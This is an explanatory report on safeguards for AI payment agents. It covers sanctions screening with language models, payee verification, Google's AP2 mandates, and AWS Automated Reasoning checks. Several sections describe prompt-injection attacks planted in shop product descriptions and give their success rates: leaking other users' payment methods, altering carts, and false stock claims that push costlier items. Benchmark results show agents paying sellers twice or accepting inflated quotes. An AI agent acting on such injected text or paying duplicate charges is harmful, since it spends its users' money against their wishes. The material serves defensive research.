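Software can fix the second error by removing punctuation and expanding known abbreviations before it compares the names. "N.P.C. Int'l" then becomes "NPC International" and scores 100. But "NVC International" still scores 94, so the false alarm remains.

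Raising the threshold to 95 would clear NVC, but it would also let through some misspellings of the listed name. The typo "NCP International", for example, has two wrong letters and would score 88. No threshold can flag that typo and also clear NVC, because NVC scores higher.

False alarms led the EU to change when banks screen for sanctions. According to the regulation's preamble, screening both parties to every transfer flagged a very high number of payments, most of which involved nobody under sanctions. An instant transfer has to arrive within 10 seconds, which leaves no time for a person to investigate, so banks rejected the flagged payments.

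Banks that offer instant transfers must now screen their own customers against the EU's sanctions list at least once a day, and immediately after any change to it. They must not screen the payer and payee against that list again during an instant transfer. For a payment to Harlow, each bank therefore relies on the other to have screened its own customer. Sanctions from other authorities, such as the United States, can still require a check on the individual payment.

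### Language models as name matchers

Allen and Hatfield tested whether language models could reduce the false alarms. They took 260 organization names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists and paired each with four others, making 2,756 pairs: an identical copy, a plausible variant of the same name or address, a similar one that belonged to somebody else, and an unrelated one. GPT-4o generated the two difficult kinds, the plausible variants and the similar ones, and the researchers reviewed them.

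Eight other models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four families, scored every pair from 0 to 100. The results were then compared with those of conventional methods at thresholds from 80 to 95. The strongest conventional method cleaned up the text first and chose among several similarity formulas.

| Models | False positives, compared with the strongest conventional method | True matches found | Time per pair |
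|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 92% fewer | 11% more | 0.45 seconds |
| Smaller | 80% fewer | 11% more | 0.34 seconds |

When the researchers cleaned up the text for the conventional methods, the models' advantage in false positives barely changed, as the NVC example would suggest. But the models' advantage in finding true matches shrank from 40% to about 17% against the average conventional method, and to 11% against the strongest.

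The models' scores also clustered near 0 and 100, so their results depended much less on the threshold. A bank could set a high threshold without losing many true matches.

The main drawback of the larger models was their speed. They took three minutes to compare 400 pairs of names, while conventional methods took about seven milliseconds. At 0.45 seconds per pair, comparing one payee with 20 similar names in sequence would take nine of the 10 seconds allowed for an instant transfer.

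Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade that uses a language model only for uncertain cases. Code first accepts identical names as matches. It then calculates a conventional score for the remaining pairs, rejects those below 45 and accepts those above 98. The rest go to the model. The cascade took 45% less time with the larger models and was just as accurate. With the fastest of them, it took about an eighth of a second per pair.

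The 92% figure may not hold at a real bank. Half of the test pairs were true matches, whereas almost no payees in ordinary business are under sanctions. A language model wrote the difficult variants, which may have favoured other language models, although the researchers used a separate model to keep the test independent. They left out individuals' names to avoid the problems of transliteration, and used only ten countries whose main languages share the Roman alphabet. Many names on the US lists come from Russian, Arabic, Chinese or Farsi. Newer models would probably be faster and more accurate, but the study doesn't show how well they handle those names.

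Nobody in the study tried to deceive the models either. A payee can choose its company name, so an attacker could try to put a prompt injection in it.

More recent work gives the model additional facts about each person or company. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes experiments in which language models help decide whether two records refer to the same sanctioned or politically exposed person or organization. OpenSanctions, which compiles such records, argues that people identify one another by context, such as where someone went to school, and that automated screening could not previously use such context. Context could separate two people with the same name, which no spelling score can do, but it could also mislead the model if it came from the payee's own invoice or website.

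### When a record is missing or out of date

Many payments skip the payee check because business customers can opt out when they submit several payments together, which is how many companies pay their suppliers. Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee* reports that in January 2026, customers opted out for 80% of the files of ordinary euro transfers and 67% of the files of instant transfers they sent through EBICS, a channel for business payments. If an agent prepares invoices for a file that skips the check, a swapped account number may go through without a warning.

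The check also depends on where the payee has an account. The European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026) counts 2,768 payment providers in the scheme in April 2026, only 25 of them outside the euro area. By comparison, 580 providers there could handle ordinary euro transfers under the Council's rules. EU countries with other currencies have until July 2027 to introduce the check. A forger can exploit this gap by opening an account at a bank that doesn't answer requests.

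Records also go out of date. If Harlow changes its legal name and the customer's supplier file keeps the old one, a legitimate payment may return "no match". If Harlow changes banks, the old account number on file may still match Harlow's name until the account closes, but the invoice will show a different number. The agent shouldn't update the file from the invoice, because a forger would ask for the same change.

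An old copy of a sanctions list is dangerous because screening against it misses names added since it was made. Software that stores the list for speed should record when it last updated its copy and stop approving payments once the copy is too old. A bank in the EU has to act on a new entry immediately, so even yesterday's copy can be too old.

### Whether a failed lookup should block the payment

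A lookup can fail because the payee's bank is slow, its system is down, or it doesn't take part in the scheme. In Luxembourg, 7% of checks were not possible, and Mambu puts the market average at about 12%. An agent that refused every payment it couldn't check would therefore hold up about 70 to 120 of every 1,000, but paying them all would give forgers a reason to choose banks that can't respond to lookups.

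Some businesses already let such payments through. Convera, an international payments company, says on its help page *Verification of Payee (VoP)* that since June 2026, euro payments from uploaded files have gone ahead automatically after a match, a close match or a failed check. This avoids delays, but it discards the warning that the rulebook requires banks to give a person after a failed check, and no one compares the two names after a close match.

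The account's history is a better basis for the decision. If the customer has paid the same Harlow account many times and its details haven't changed, a failed lookup adds little risk, and the agent can pay within its usual limits. If the account is new or has changed, the lookup may be the only outside evidence of who holds it, so the agent should hold the payment, even if an honest supplier has to wait. An invoice due in two weeks leaves time to retry the lookup or call the supplier, but an instant transfer to a forger may be impossible to recover.

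Retrying the check makes sense after a timeout but not when the payee's bank is outside the scheme. An agent can't always distinguish the two, because the check may return "not possible" for both. The European Payments Council has proposed more detailed codes for the next version of its rules, due to take effect in November 2027. Until then, the software could retry once or twice and then pass the payment to a person.

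The company has to build these rules into its own software, because the regulation leaves the decision to the payer. The software can hold the payment before the agent authorizes it.

If the law requires a sanctions check on a transaction, a lookup that fails should always stop the payment. This applies even to a payee with a long history, because an authority may have added them to the list that morning. Paying a sanctioned company can break the law even if the invoice, name and account are all genuine.

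## Checking a purchase against what the user asked for: the Agent Payments Protocol

A bank can confirm who holds an account, but it has no record of what the customer wanted to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates that record using mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay. The shop and the payment companies check the mandates before any money moves.

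Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. Work on the core specification continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, according to the AP2 website.

### One pair of shoes

The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for a limited-edition sneaker, the SuperShoe, which costs $199 at a shop called Demo Merchant. Suppose a user will pay up to $200 for one pair and wants it bought as soon as it goes on sale, when they expect to be asleep. The purchase has six steps.

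1. The agent drafts the user's conditions: one pair of this shoe, from Demo Merchant, for at most $200. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model, shows them to the user.
2. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface signs an open Checkout Mandate, which lists the permitted items and shops, and an open Payment Mandate, which limits the payment. Both name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
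3. The shoe goes on sale and the agent puts a pair in its cart. The shop signs the finished checkout: one pair, $199.
4. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for this purchase. Each contains a hash of the shop's signed checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the checkout.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks them and issues a payment token for this purchase.
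6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the shop. The shop checks the mandates and passes the token to its payment processor, which takes the money. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If the user is awake, the process is shorter because the trusted surface shows the finished cart and the user signs the closed mandates directly. AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key instead of the user's, as long as the verifiers trust that company.

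Each verifier looks at a different part of the purchase.

| Verifier | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Shop | The signatures are valid, the checkout is the one the shop signed, and the items and the shop meet the user's conditions |
| Credential provider | The signatures are valid, and the amount, payee and payment method meet the user's conditions |
| Payment processor | The token belongs to this checkout |

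AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specification requires deterministic code for all these checks, even if the shop uses a language model to talk to customers' agents. If someone changed the price to $249 after the shop signed, the hash would no longer match. If the shop itself had signed a checkout for $249, the hash would match but the payment would exceed the $200 limit. A thief who copied the open mandates couldn't use them without the agent's private key, and the mandates in the documentation's example expire after an hour.

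The item check can also handle choices. In another example from the documentation, the user wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A cart with red shoes and socks passes, but one with both pairs of shoes and no socks fails. Although the user permitted either color, the code has to match every item to a separate requirement.

### How the names changed between versions

Version 0.1 used different names for the mandates, and many descriptions of AP2 still use them.

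| Version 0.1 | Closest equivalent in version 0.2 | What it records | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent Mandate | Open Checkout and Payment Mandates | What the agent may buy while the user is away | The user |
| Cart Mandate | Closed Checkout Mandate | The final items and price | The shop signs the cart, then the user approves it; in version 0.2 the agent can do so within the open mandates |
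| Payment Mandate | Closed Payment Mandate | The payment for that cart | The user, or in version 0.2 the agent within the open mandates |

The new names don't correspond exactly to the old ones. In version 0.1 of AP2, the Intent Mandate included the agent's plain-language understanding of the request, and a shop that found it too vague could ask the user to choose. The open mandates in version 0.2 contain conditions that code can evaluate. The Payment Mandate's main purpose in version 0.1 was to show card networks and banks that an agent was involved. In version 0.2, the credential provider must check it before releasing a payment token.

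### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

AP2 does not keep malicious text away from the agent. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. It lists, as one threat, an injection that makes the agent choose a bad product. The protocol therefore checks the finished purchase against the user's conditions to limit the damage a hijacked agent can do.

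How much harm a hijacked agent can do depends on the conditions the user sets. With the SuperShoe mandates, the agent can at worst buy the right shoe for $200. If the user had instead listed 40 acceptable shoes from five shops, with a limit of $300, the agent could spend $300 on the least suitable of them and every check would pass.

Developers can also leave the conditions out. In the study described below, Louck, Dvir and Stulman found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present omits them. The protocol's software treats an empty list of conditions as satisfied, so the only protection left is the user's own review of the cart.

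Another weakness is that an agent might reuse an open mandate, which should pay for only one order unless the user has allowed recurring payments. AP2 requires the agent's software to wait for a signed rejection before it tries the mandate again, and to keep the model from tampering with that rejection. Credential providers and card networks "may" refuse overlapping purchases, but the security document doesn't require them to. A $200 limit could therefore allow two $200 purchases if the agent's software fails and no one else blocks the second.

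### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves that the key holder approved a particular record and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show why the agent put those items in the cart.

The first version of AP2 illustrates this in a table of possible disputes. In one, an agent picks blue shoes when the user asked for red, and the user approves the cart without noticing. The signed mandate correctly lists the blue shoes, so it would help the shop in a dispute by proving that the user approved them. *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related standard for online shops called the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), describes the Checkout Mandate as protection for the business and the Payment Mandate as protection for the funds.

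If the user is away, the verifiers can compare the purchase with the open mandates. They would catch the blue shoes if the mandate permitted only red ones, but not if the agent had misunderstood the request and drafted a mandate for blue ones that the user then signed.

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analyzed version 0.2 of AP2 and identified 48 threats, eight of which they rated high-risk. AP2's signatures don't cover the catalog entries, tool results and messages between agents that influence the cart before anyone signs it, so an attacker who can change this material doesn't need to forge anything. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight high-risk threats, but on a system they had built themselves, because they found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test.

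### Three attacks through product descriptions

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, measured how often a dishonest shop could exploit this gap. Earlier in the year, *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) had warned that injections could bias an agent's choice of product or expose another user's data. Louck and colleagues tested such attacks on a larger scale, using AP2's unmodified sample code for version 0.2 and 51 fictional users. The only thing the attacker controlled was the shop's side of the transaction, including its product descriptions. (Their paper uses the mandate names from version 0.1.)

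| Effect of the shop's text | Model | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fetched another user's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| The cart differed from what the shop had displayed | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| The agent chose a costlier item | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |
| The agent chose a costlier item | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90 | 23.3% |

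The sample agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by default. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was about three times as likely to choose the more expensive item.

The 90% and 56% figures come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers improved the attacks' wording. In the first round, the attacks succeeded 32% and 14% of the time. The higher figures are a fair estimate for an attacker who has time to practice, but a first attempt would succeed less often. The attacks also stole only labels for payment methods, such as a card's brand and last four digits, which a thief couldn't spend directly.

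The sample agent can fetch another user's payment methods because it requests them from the wallet by email address and chooses the address itself. It does this before any cart exists, so no condition in a mandate can apply. Google accepted the researchers' report of this flaw as a moderate-severity bug, but the flaw was still present when they wrote the paper.

The attack that sells a more expensive item makes a false factual claim, whereas the other two give the agent instructions. For instance, it may say that the cheaper product is no longer available and the more expensive one has replaced it. A model may be trained to ignore instructions in a product description, but this claim isn't an instruction, and a shopping agent is supposed to take stock information into account. The forged bill that got past PIGuard in the AutoDojo test worked similarly.

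This attack succeeded on all 17 Google models in the study, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%, and 41.1% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time on Claude Opus 5, which tended to check availability with the shop, suggest a third product, or decline to recommend the unfamiliar brand. Larger models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was initially zero because the researchers' length limit cut off its answers before it could name a product. With a higher limit, the rate was 61.9%.

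The researchers also tested Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the text of the strongest false claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched a web page containing the same text, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials, and it never did so when the page lacked the claim. These samples are small. The result for fetched pages matters more because a shopping agent normally gets product information by fetching it.

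A company could reduce the risk by choosing a model that resists these claims, such as Claude Opus 5, which resisted them. The organizations that maintain AP2 can't choose the model for everyone who uses the protocol, so Louck and colleagues propose A-VIP, a design whose checks work with any model.

### Tying the payment lookup to the session

A-VIP removes the email address from the agent's request for payment methods. The agent sends only the current session's identifier, and the credential provider identifies the user from the login for that session. A malicious product description can still contain an instruction to look up another user, but the request has no field for naming that person.

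The provider returns a token that works once, for one cart and one shop, and expires within five minutes. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that the provider could prevent the leak more simply, by rejecting any lookup for an account that doesn't belong to the session. But the token also stops a thief from using a stolen authorization at another shop or for another cart.

The researchers checked these rules with a program that explores every possible sequence of events in a small model of the system, with three users, two sessions and three shops. The program found no way to break the rules. This result depends on sound signatures and an honest credential provider. An error in a company's own implementation could still expose data.

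### Comparing the cart with the listing

A-VIP also records each product's identifier, price and currency when the shop displays it. Before accepting a cart, code compares every line with that record, checks the quantity against the user's request, and adds up the total. It also confirms that the payment will go to the shop that displayed the product.

Suppose the user asks for one pair of running shoes and sets no price limit. Demo Merchant displays the SuperShoe at $199 and another suitable shoe, the MaxShoe, at $249. These are some of the carts the agent might bring back.

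| Cart | Comparison with the listing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SuperShoe $199, total $199 | Everything matches | Accepted |
| SuperShoe $229, total $229 | The listed price is $199 | Refused |
| SuperShoe $199, care kit $15, total $214 | The shop displayed no care kit | Refused |
| SuperShoe $199, total $209 | The lines add up to $199 | Refused |
| SuperShoe $199, payable to another shop | Demo Merchant displayed the shoe | Refused |
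| MaxShoe $249, total $249 | Everything matches | Accepted |

This comparison doesn't depend on the wording of the attack, but A-VIP's secondary layer, a text scanner, does. When two language models rewrote attack texts to get past the scanner, they succeeded with 79% of the instructions to alter a cart. The scanner also flagged six of 50 harmless but unusual texts.

Taxes, shipping and discounts can pass the comparison if they appear as separate lines that the shop displayed or the user authorized. If an honest shop raised its price between the listing and the checkout, the cart would presumably fail until the agent reloaded the listing. Louck and colleagues report no false positives, but they measured this on only 68 carts, all containing displayed products at displayed prices and none from a working shop. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

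Louck and colleagues assume that an honest agent records the listing. It would be safer for ordinary code to copy the identifiers and prices directly from the shop's data, since the shop's text could mislead the model.

AP2's existing conditions can stop some of these attacks when developers fill them in. The researchers applied two of the conditions to the results of successful attacks on 27 models. A list of permitted payees stopped all 634 payments redirected to an attacker. A price limit equal to the displayed price stopped all 534 inflated prices. The limit stopped none of the 597 carts with an extra item because their totals hadn't changed, and only the line-by-line comparison catches these.

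### Why the costlier item can be shown but not blocked

The last cart in the table could be the result of an attack in which the shop falsely claimed that the SuperShoe had been discontinued, leading the agent to choose the MaxShoe. But the cart contains a real product at its displayed price, and the total is correct. A-VIP's cart checks accepted all 68 carts from successful attacks of this kind, as the researchers intended.

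A stricter check on the cart wouldn't help, because an honest agent would produce exactly the same cart if the SuperShoe really had sold out, or if its user preferred the better shoe. Code that blocked the dishonest purchase would also block these legitimate ones, since the cart contains no evidence about whether the shop's claim is true. The shop's own stock records can't be relied on either, because the shop is suspected of lying.

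The software can detect the extra $50. A-VIP finds the cheapest product that meets the user's request and requires confirmation if the agent has chosen a more expensive one. This rule caught all 68 attack carts. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests in which a more expensive product was the right choice and the user had given no budget. It never required confirmation in eight similar requests that included a budget.

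Louck and colleagues write that a budget removes the unnecessary prompts without reducing coverage. That seems true only if the budget is tight. If the user had allowed up to $250 for shoes, the $249 MaxShoe would be within budget and, as they describe the rule, would trigger no prompt. A $200 limit would stop the purchase, but to set it, the user would have to know roughly what the right shoe costs.

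The rule also doesn't catch a false claim that promotes a worse shoe at the same price, because the user would spend nothing extra. Like the confirmation step in Chrome, it depends on the user reading the prompt. A useful prompt would show both shoes, both prices and the shop's reason for the switch, so the user could question the claim about stock instead of only approving a total.

### Genuine sellers who charge too much

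A seller can deliver the product it promised and still overcharge, by asking for more than the listed price or asking for payment twice.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, November 2026) tested 12 models on 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers. The agents made real but tiny payments in USDC, a cryptocurrency linked to the dollar, through the x402 protocol. Each task had a budget, and code compared the agent's payments with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the agent's expense report.

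Sellers' traps succeeded at least once against nine of the 12 models. Quotes above the listed price succeeded in 60 of 343 encounters (17.5%), and requests to pay again for something the agent had already bought succeeded in 52 of 108 (48.1%). Together, these two simple tricks accounted for 79% of successful traps.

The differences between models were large.

| Model | Tasks passed, of 80 | Tasks in which a trap worked | Average cost per task |
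|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 0 | $1.15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 1 | $1.43 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78 | 0 | $0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 0 | $0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 10 | $0.44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 28 | $0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 26 | $0.07 |

The cost includes the data and the use of the model. GPT-6.1 Sol avoided every trap and cost less per task than Claude Sonnet 5.5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a company wouldn't have to buy the most expensive model to get a careful one. Models from the same company also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay twice, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed to every one.

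In one task, a seller asked both Claude models to pay another $0.001 for a company filing they had already bought. Sonnet paid, while Opus refused and bought the filing from another seller for $0.010. Opus passed and Sonnet failed, although Sonnet spent $0.009 less. Paying twice is a bad habit for an agent with a larger budget, but the pass rates measure whether agents follow the rules, not how much money they lose.

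The same caution applies to the study's headline estimate that agents waste between $21.0 and $70.8 of every $100. The estimate counts the full cost of every failed payment task as waste. It also includes 76 separate research questions, where an answer that earned 80% of the points counts as wasting 20% of its cost. For Claude Fable 5.2, $19.60 of the $21.0 came from points lost on research answers, and none came from payment errors.

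Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which developed the benchmark and runs the service they used to access all 12 models. Each model attempted each task only once, but differences as large as the one between 79 and 36 passes are unlikely to be due to chance.

They recommend comparing the quote with the listed price and looking for an earlier receipt for the same item before each payment. Ordinary code can do both checks. The receipt check must distinguish a double charge from a second, intended purchase, even when the seller, item and amount are identical. The simplest solution is for the software to give each intended purchase its own number and block a second payment under the same number.

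### When honest prices move too

The price check is harder when honest sellers also change their prices. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, September 2026) examines 20 kinds of payment fraud. In six of them the seller is who it claims to be, so neither an allowlist nor a check of the account holder's name would catch the fraud. The researchers generated artificial traffic based on data from real agent payments. They set their detection software to flag at most about 10% of honest sessions, where a session is a series of actions by one agent.

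| What the genuine seller does | Sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| Charges 15% to 70% too much | 3% |
| Charges some buyers more than others | 6% |
| Adds a charge for nothing | 0% |
| Reveals extra charges in stages | 43% |
| Provokes repeated payments | 100% |
| Delivers a cheaper service than the buyer paid for | 4% |
| Nothing wrong (honest sessions) | 6.5% |

The software flagged overcharging sellers no more often than honest ones. In 14.6% of honest purchases, the final price was more than 15% above the quote, and in 4.8% it was more than 45% above. To keep false alarms within the limit, the software could flag only prices more than 45% above the quote, so a seller who added 30% to every bill would not be flagged. The sellers in Agent Money Benchmark had fixed list prices, which made any higher quote suspicious.

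Repeated payments were easy to detect. The check caught all 28 sessions with a dishonest seller and 410 of the 411 in which the agent had paid twice by accident. The buyer should refuse the second payment in either case. This is a good task to handle outside the model, because the models in the other benchmark often agreed to pay again.

A binding quote would help protect buyers against overcharging. Under x402, the seller names a price and the agent pays before receiving anything. Srivastava and Paul suggest that protocols with a separate checkout step would let software compare the final charge with an earlier, fixed quote. AP2's signed checkout provides such a quote, but a seller could still inflate the quote itself. Srivastava and Paul had no data from a protocol of this kind, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

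The percentages for each type of fraud come from only 23 to 46 sessions and could be off by up to 19 points. Both researchers work at Gordon AI, which released the benchmark and the detection software and may benefit from attention to a problem that existing security tools don't address. But its software also did badly on most of the overcharging tests, so bias in its favor is less of a concern.

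### When a review costs more than the payment

Human review, the obvious fallback for an unusual purchase, can cost far more than the purchase itself. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's data was $0.007, and they assumed that a human review costs $1, or 143 times as much. The assumption is modest, since $1 buys only 72 seconds of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour. Even if every flagged payment were fraudulent and the reviewer stopped them all, the company would spend $1 to save less than a cent on the median payment.

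In the paper's test, running the detection software cost $138 to protect $18 of payments, including $123 for reviews, though a table in the paper gives the total as about $130. Even with cheaper reviews, at $0.10 each, the total cost was 1.3 times the value of the payments.

Larger payments did. The figures below keep the review at $1 and the software's error rates unchanged.

| Median payment | Total cost as a share of the money protected |
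|---|---|
| $0.007 | 720% |
| $0.05 | 120% |
| $0.50 | 30% |
| $5.00 | 22% |
| $500 | 21% |

Srivastava and Paul put the break-even point near $0.05, but they define it as the point where the safeguard costs as much as all the payments it protects, which no company would accept. The 21% that remains for large payments is mostly fraud the software missed. That figure would probably be much lower in ordinary business, because about a fifth of the test sessions contained an attack.

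A $1 review would add about 0.5% to the price of the $199 shoes and about 0.05% to the $1,840 Harlow Paper invoice. A-VIP's confirmation prompt is also reasonable for a pair of shoes. But an agent that buys data thousands of times a day, for less than a cent each time, can't ask its user about every purchase.

Srivastava and Paul conclude that, at these prices, a person should review an agent only after enough evidence has built up, instead of reviewing individual payments. The same approach could work for sellers. A seller that adds 30% to a $0.007 charge overcharges by $0.0021 each time, so a $1 review that ends the practice pays for itself if it prevents about 476 more overcharges. Payments over x402 are irreversible, so the review can't recover what the agent has already lost, and only a spending limit caps the loss before the review happens.

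## Checking compliance conclusions with formal logic: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Mandates and price checks work on fields that ordinary code can compare. But companies usually write their payment policies in prose, which an agent can misread, for instance by inventing an exemption from the requirement for a second signature. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks to catch such errors. It translates a written policy into logical rules, translates an agent's answer into the same variables, and uses a solver to determine whether the answer follows from the rules. A language model drafts these rules, whereas a person wrote the payment rules in the APort Vault experiment.

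### From a written policy to logical rules

The service prepares a policy in four steps. An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, explain them in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

1. Software splits the policy into short passages.
2. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that logic can express, and writes variables and rules for them. If it makes a syntax error, it receives the error message and tries again.
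3. Software merges variables from different passages that appear to mean the same thing.
4. A person can review the result. Software helps by flagging contradictory rules and unused variables, showing each rule in structured English, and generating test cases.

At run time, language models translate each answer into premises (the facts it takes as given) and a conclusion. A solver, the same kind of program that Proof-Gated Signing uses, then tests the conclusion against the rules.

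### One transfer and three results

Suppose a bank has this policy: "Transfers above $10,000 need a verified identity and a second approval. With both, they may proceed." The language model defines four variables.

| Variable | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `amount` | Number | Size of the transfer in dollars |
| `identityVerified` | True or false | The bank has verified the customer's identity |
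| `secondApproval` | True or false | A second employee has approved the transfer |
| `mayProceed` | True or false | The policy permits the transfer |

It then writes one rule for each sentence:

R1: (amount > 10000 ∧ mayProceed) → (identityVerified ∧ secondApproval)

R2: (amount > 10000 ∧ identityVerified ∧ secondApproval) → mayProceed

Here ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The service stores rules in a standard notation that puts each operator first, so R2 becomes `(=> (and (> amount 10000) identityVerified secondApproval) mayProceed)`.

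A customer whose identity the bank has verified wants to transfer $14,500. The agent concludes that the transfer may proceed, which translates to `mayProceed`. The solver looks for values that satisfy the rules and the premises, once with `mayProceed` true and once with it false. The result depends on the second approval.

| Second approval | Premises | Can `mayProceed` be true? | Can it be false? | Result |
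|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given | amount = 14500 ∧ identityVerified ∧ secondApproval | Yes | No | Valid |
| Not given | amount = 14500 ∧ identityVerified ∧ ¬secondApproval | No | Yes | Invalid |
| Not mentioned | amount = 14500 ∧ identityVerified | Yes | Yes | Undecided |

In the first case, the premises meet all three conditions of R2, so `mayProceed` must be true. In the second, R1 allows `mayProceed` to be true only with a second approval, which the premises rule out. In the third, the solver finds one solution in which there is a second approval and the transfer may proceed, and another in which there is no second approval and the transfer may not proceed. AWS calls this result "satisfiable" and returns both solutions, which show that the missing fact is the second approval.

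With R1 alone, without the policy's second sentence, even the first case would be undecided, because "need" gives only a necessary condition for a transfer. A transfer of $8,000 is undecided even with both rules, because neither covers it.

The service returns other results for text it can't evaluate. "Impossible" means that the premises contradict the rules, or that the rules contradict each other in the situation described. The service also reports when it can't translate the text, when its translations disagree, or when the text is too complex.

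The solver is most useful when a policy allows many combinations. In An and colleagues' example, a senior has $35.40 to visit a park in the low season. With the full senior discount, the visit costs $35.75, and a chatbot answers that the money isn't enough. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with the chatbot. But visitors can buy $1 credits for $0.60 each if they accept a smaller discount. The solver found that 15 credits bring the total to about $35.34, so it did not confirm the chatbot's answer.

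### What the 99% figure measures

An and colleagues tested the service on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about documents in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and added 186 that the service shouldn't confirm. They made most of these by removing a condition, reversing the answer or merging contradictory answers, and 14 came from questions the documents don't answer. They ran each of the 563 cases three times, for 1,689 decisions. Nobody reviewed the automatically generated rules.

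The service wrongly confirmed an answer 10 times. An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrongful confirmations:

soundness = 1 − 10 / 1,689 = 99.4%

But the service confirmed only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. The model can revise an unconfirmed answer, or a person can review it. At that rate, though, if a bank's agent reached 1,000 correct conclusions a day, about 850 of them would need revision or review.

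A system can easily achieve high soundness by confirming very little. One that confirmed nothing would score 100%. Even one that confirmed everything would score 67% on this test, because two-thirds of the answers were correct. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, but they chose it because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to be wrongly approved.

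A compliance officer looking at a confirmed answer needs to know instead how likely the confirmation is to be wrong. In the test, 10 of 179 confirmations (5.6%) were wrong. If the agent got a tenth of its answers wrong instead of a third, and the checks had the same error rates, about 1.3% of confirmations would be wrong.

The researchers compared the service with language models acting as judges, fact-checking methods and other logic-based systems. One of the fact-checkers, SelfCheckGPT, looks for inconsistencies between several answers from a model. LINC is an earlier system that translates text into logic.

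| Method | Soundness | Correct answers confirmed | Confirmations that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1 of 76 |
| Automated Reasoning checks | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 of 179 |
| Language-model judge, three votes in agreement | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 of 396 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 49 of 671 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 86.3% | 118 of 1,094 |

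Only LINC and Amazon's service passed the researchers' target of 99% soundness, and LINC failed to process 696 of the 1,689 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 confirmed more than three times as many correct answers as Amazon's service. About 7.3% of Sonnet's confirmations were wrong, compared with 5.6% of the service's, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the service's advantage in soundness therefore comes from confirming fewer answers. Current models would probably be better judges than Sonnet 4.5, but they could also improve the service's translations.

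AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeated the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The 2025 announcement doesn't define accuracy or describe a test. In An and colleagues' test, the service classified 42.4% of all answers correctly, which is accuracy in the usual sense. A buyer who took AWS's claim to mean that the service recognizes 99% of correct answers would be badly misled.

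### When the translation is wrong

The solver's proof covers only the formal rules and premises, so a mistake in translating either can produce a correct proof of a false conclusion. If the language model wrote "or" instead of "and" in both R1 and R2, a verified identity alone would be enough, and the solver would find the $14,500 transfer valid without a second approval. If it made the mistake only in R2, the rules would contradict each other in this case, and the result would be "impossible", which would at least reveal a problem.

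An and colleagues found a real contradiction of this kind in Ryanair's refund policy. An early sentence denies a refund to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. A later section makes exceptions, including one for passengers the airline refused to let board. The language model turned both into rules without connecting them, so a question about denied boarding came back as "impossible". A bank's policy could cause the same error if it stated the second-approval rule and exempted payroll transfers several pages later.

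The translation of the answer can also be wrong. Suppose the agent writes that the customer has sent a copy of a passport. One language model might set `identityVerified` to true, while another might leave it out because nobody has checked the copy.

The service therefore has three language models translate each answer separately. The solver compares the translations by meaning, so different wording of the same logic counts as agreement. For each pair of premises P and conclusion C, it computes:

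confidence = translations that imply P → C without contradicting P / all translations

By default, all three translations must agree before the service gives a verdict. In the ConditionalQA test, this reduced incorrect confirmations from 27 with a single translation to 10, but it also reduced correct ones from 317 to 169. The extra translations bring the average delay to between 5 and 15 seconds, which a bank could accept for a large transfer but not for an instant payment.

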